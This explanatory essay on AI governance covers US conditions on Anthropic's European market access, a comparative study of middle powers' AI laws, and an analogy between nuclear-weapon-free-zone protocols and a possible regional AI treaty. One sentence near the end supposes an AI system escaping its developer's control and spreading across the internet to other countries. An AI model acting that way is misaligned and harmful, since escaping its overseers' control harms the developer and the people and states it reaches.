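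IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports that Anthropic accepted three conditions for lifting the order: to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to coordinate with officials on safety standards and release procedures for current and future models. Within weeks, these conditions had given the US government a role in Anthropic's releases that the AI Act doesn't give the European Commission.

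The episode also showed a weakness in using market access as leverage, because the host state may keep a model out of Europe before the Commission does. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen responded at the G7 summit in June by calling for the EU and the United States to be "strong partners in AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*).

TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor* reports that she later warned that Europe's progress would be at the mercy of others if it had to rely on foreign AI. She mentioned the American order and a Chinese proposal in October to control exports of model weights. A report presented to her that day counted 59 notable models from the United States in the previous year, 35 from China and 2 from Europe, including Britain.

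### Rules in other middle powers

Developers might find European rules harder to ignore if many other countries adopted similar ones. Schwab and colleagues found little sign of this in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Apart from the EU, only South Korea uses a capability threshold or official designation to determine which models its rules cover. Fifteen others rely on written descriptions or the type of content a model produces, and three have no definition.

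South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026 and also covers foreign companies whose activities affect Korean users. It requires developers of the largest models to assess and manage risks. But the maximum fine, 30 million won (about $20,000), is too small to have much influence on a leading developer.

Across the study, 46 percent of the provisions on risk assessment made a public authority responsible for the assessment, usually after a model's release. Fewer than a quarter required anyone to share the results with a named authority, so a developer could often identify a serious risk without having to tell the government. Bans covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Regulators must therefore usually wait for misuse before they can act.

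Outside the EU and South Korea, requirements for developers to assess risks appeared only in bills. Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria had drafted such requirements but not enacted them by the end of July 2026.

These findings give some support to Leicht's criticism of the strategy. As Schwab and colleagues summarise it, he argues that governments have repeatedly delayed parts of the AI Act, that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that technology laws that apply abroad worked better when few people paid attention to them. The US government now treats control of AI as a national priority, so it is less likely to overlook a European fine. Leicht would rather these countries regulated how people use models.

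Schwab and colleagues agree that middle powers acting individually cannot write treaties that restrain frontier developers. They think these countries can still close gaps in their own laws and build the testing and reporting systems that a later agreement would need. Their study covers what rules require but not how companies respond, so it does not settle the dispute. They also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which helps the EU score well.

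The Commission sent its requests to developers after the study's data cutoff. The requests show that the EU is willing to start enforcement, but Leicht doubts whether it would restrict or heavily fine an American company over Washington's objections.

### The African Union and ASEAN

The African Union's 55 members adopted a Continental AI Strategy in 2024. It recommends national laws, shared standards and investment in data, skills and computing, but does not bind member governments or companies. The 2025 Africa Declaration on AI is also non-binding. It proposes a $60 billion fund for African AI, which could bring business to foreign chip suppliers and developers without requiring the developers to test their models.

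A binding African text could take a long time. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014 that needed only 15 ratifications, but it did not take effect until 2023.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in 2024 and added advice on generative AI in 2025. The guide gives companies voluntary recommendations on matters such as human oversight and risk assessment. Foreign developers can use it as a common reference across the region, but each government can set stricter rules, as Vietnam did when it passed an AI law in December 2025.

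Neither organisation has a body like the Commission that could order a foreign developer to withdraw a model. Their texts make the market more predictable for outside companies and require little of them.

### How nuclear-weapon-free zones involve outside powers

Africa and Southeast Asia have made stronger demands of outside powers over nuclear weapons. The states of a region create a nuclear-weapon-free zone by joining a treaty that forbids them to make, acquire or host nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA inspections. They ask the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to ratify a separate protocol. A power that ratifies it promises to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members, but it keeps its arsenal and gets no vote on the treaty.

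The United States and China have responded as follows to the protocols containing this promise:

| Zone | Treaty opened | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1967 | Ratified in 1971 | Ratified in 1974 |
| South Pacific | 1985 | Signed in 1996, not ratified | Ratified in 1988 |
| Southeast Asia | 1995 | Not signed | Not signed |
| Africa | 1996 | Signed in 1996, not ratified | Ratified in 1997 |
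| Central Asia | 2006 | Signed in 2014, not ratified | Ratified in 2015 |

Britain, France and Russia have also ratified the protocols for every zone except Southeast Asia.

All five nuclear powers had ratified the relevant protocol to Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty by 1979. The treaty's full entry into force depended partly on those ratifications, but its drafters let each regional state waive the conditions for itself. Most did, so the treaty took effect for them before the last nuclear power ratified.

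The nuclear powers could easily accept the Latin American protocol because it required them to give up little. After the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962, none of them depended on nuclear bases in the region's independent states, and the United States had a strong interest in keeping Soviet weapons out. The protocol also commits nuclear powers not to attack members of the zone with nuclear weapons. Several nuclear powers added statements interpreting this promise. The United States, for instance, said it would reconsider its obligation if a member attacked with a nuclear power's help.

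Southeast Asia's protocol is stricter. It prohibits nuclear powers from using nuclear weapons against members of the zone or from anywhere inside it. The zone includes members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from their coasts. An American submarine in Philippine waters therefore could not fire a nuclear weapon at a target outside Southeast Asia, even in a war that involved no member of the zone.

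This would be a drawback in an area where American and Chinese forces both operate. China also has territorial claims in the South China Sea that overlap with the zone. ASEAN and the five nuclear powers agreed on a revised text in 2011 and planned to sign it in July 2012, but ASEAN postponed the ceremony after Britain, France and Russia proposed reservations. China said in July 2025 that it was ready to sign, but none of the five had signed by the end of that year.

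### What an AI protocol might ask

A regional AI treaty could use the same structure. What follows is an analogy with the nuclear zones, with illustrative terms, and not an existing draft. Members might agree not to develop, host or use AI agents that can carry out serious cyberattacks without human control, and let inspectors visit large data centres. A separate protocol would ask the United States and China to promise four things:

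1. They would not use such agents against members' power grids, hospitals or other essential services.
2. They would not operate them from data centres in the region.
3. They would make their companies follow the treaty's rules when working there.
4. They would warn members of any AI incident that might reach them.

The third promise has a precedent in another Latin American protocol, under which the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands apply the zone's rules to their own territories in the region. An AI protocol would similarly apply regional rules to foreign-owned data centres.

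The difference between Latin America and Southeast Asia suggests that a state with leading AI developers would be more willing to promise not to attack a region than to accept limits on its actions elsewhere. In 2015 the UN General Assembly, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding report that said states should not deliberately damage critical infrastructure through unlawful cyber operations. A promise not to attack the region would make part of that position a treaty duty. Limits on actions elsewhere could affect an American data centre in Malaysia that served customers or armed forces outside the region, so the United States might object to them as it has to limits on submarines in Southeast Asia.

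A host state would give up little under such a protocol because it could still train any model at home, but the region would gain limited protection for the same reason. If a developer in Texas lost control of an AI system, the system could spread through the internet to a country in the zone without anyone having violated the protocol. Deliberate violations could also be hard to prove, since a state can hide the source of a cyberattack more easily than the source of a nuclear strike.

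Even modest promises might be signed but not ratified. American presidents have signed the protocols for three nuclear-weapon-free zones since 1996, but the Senate has not approved any of them.
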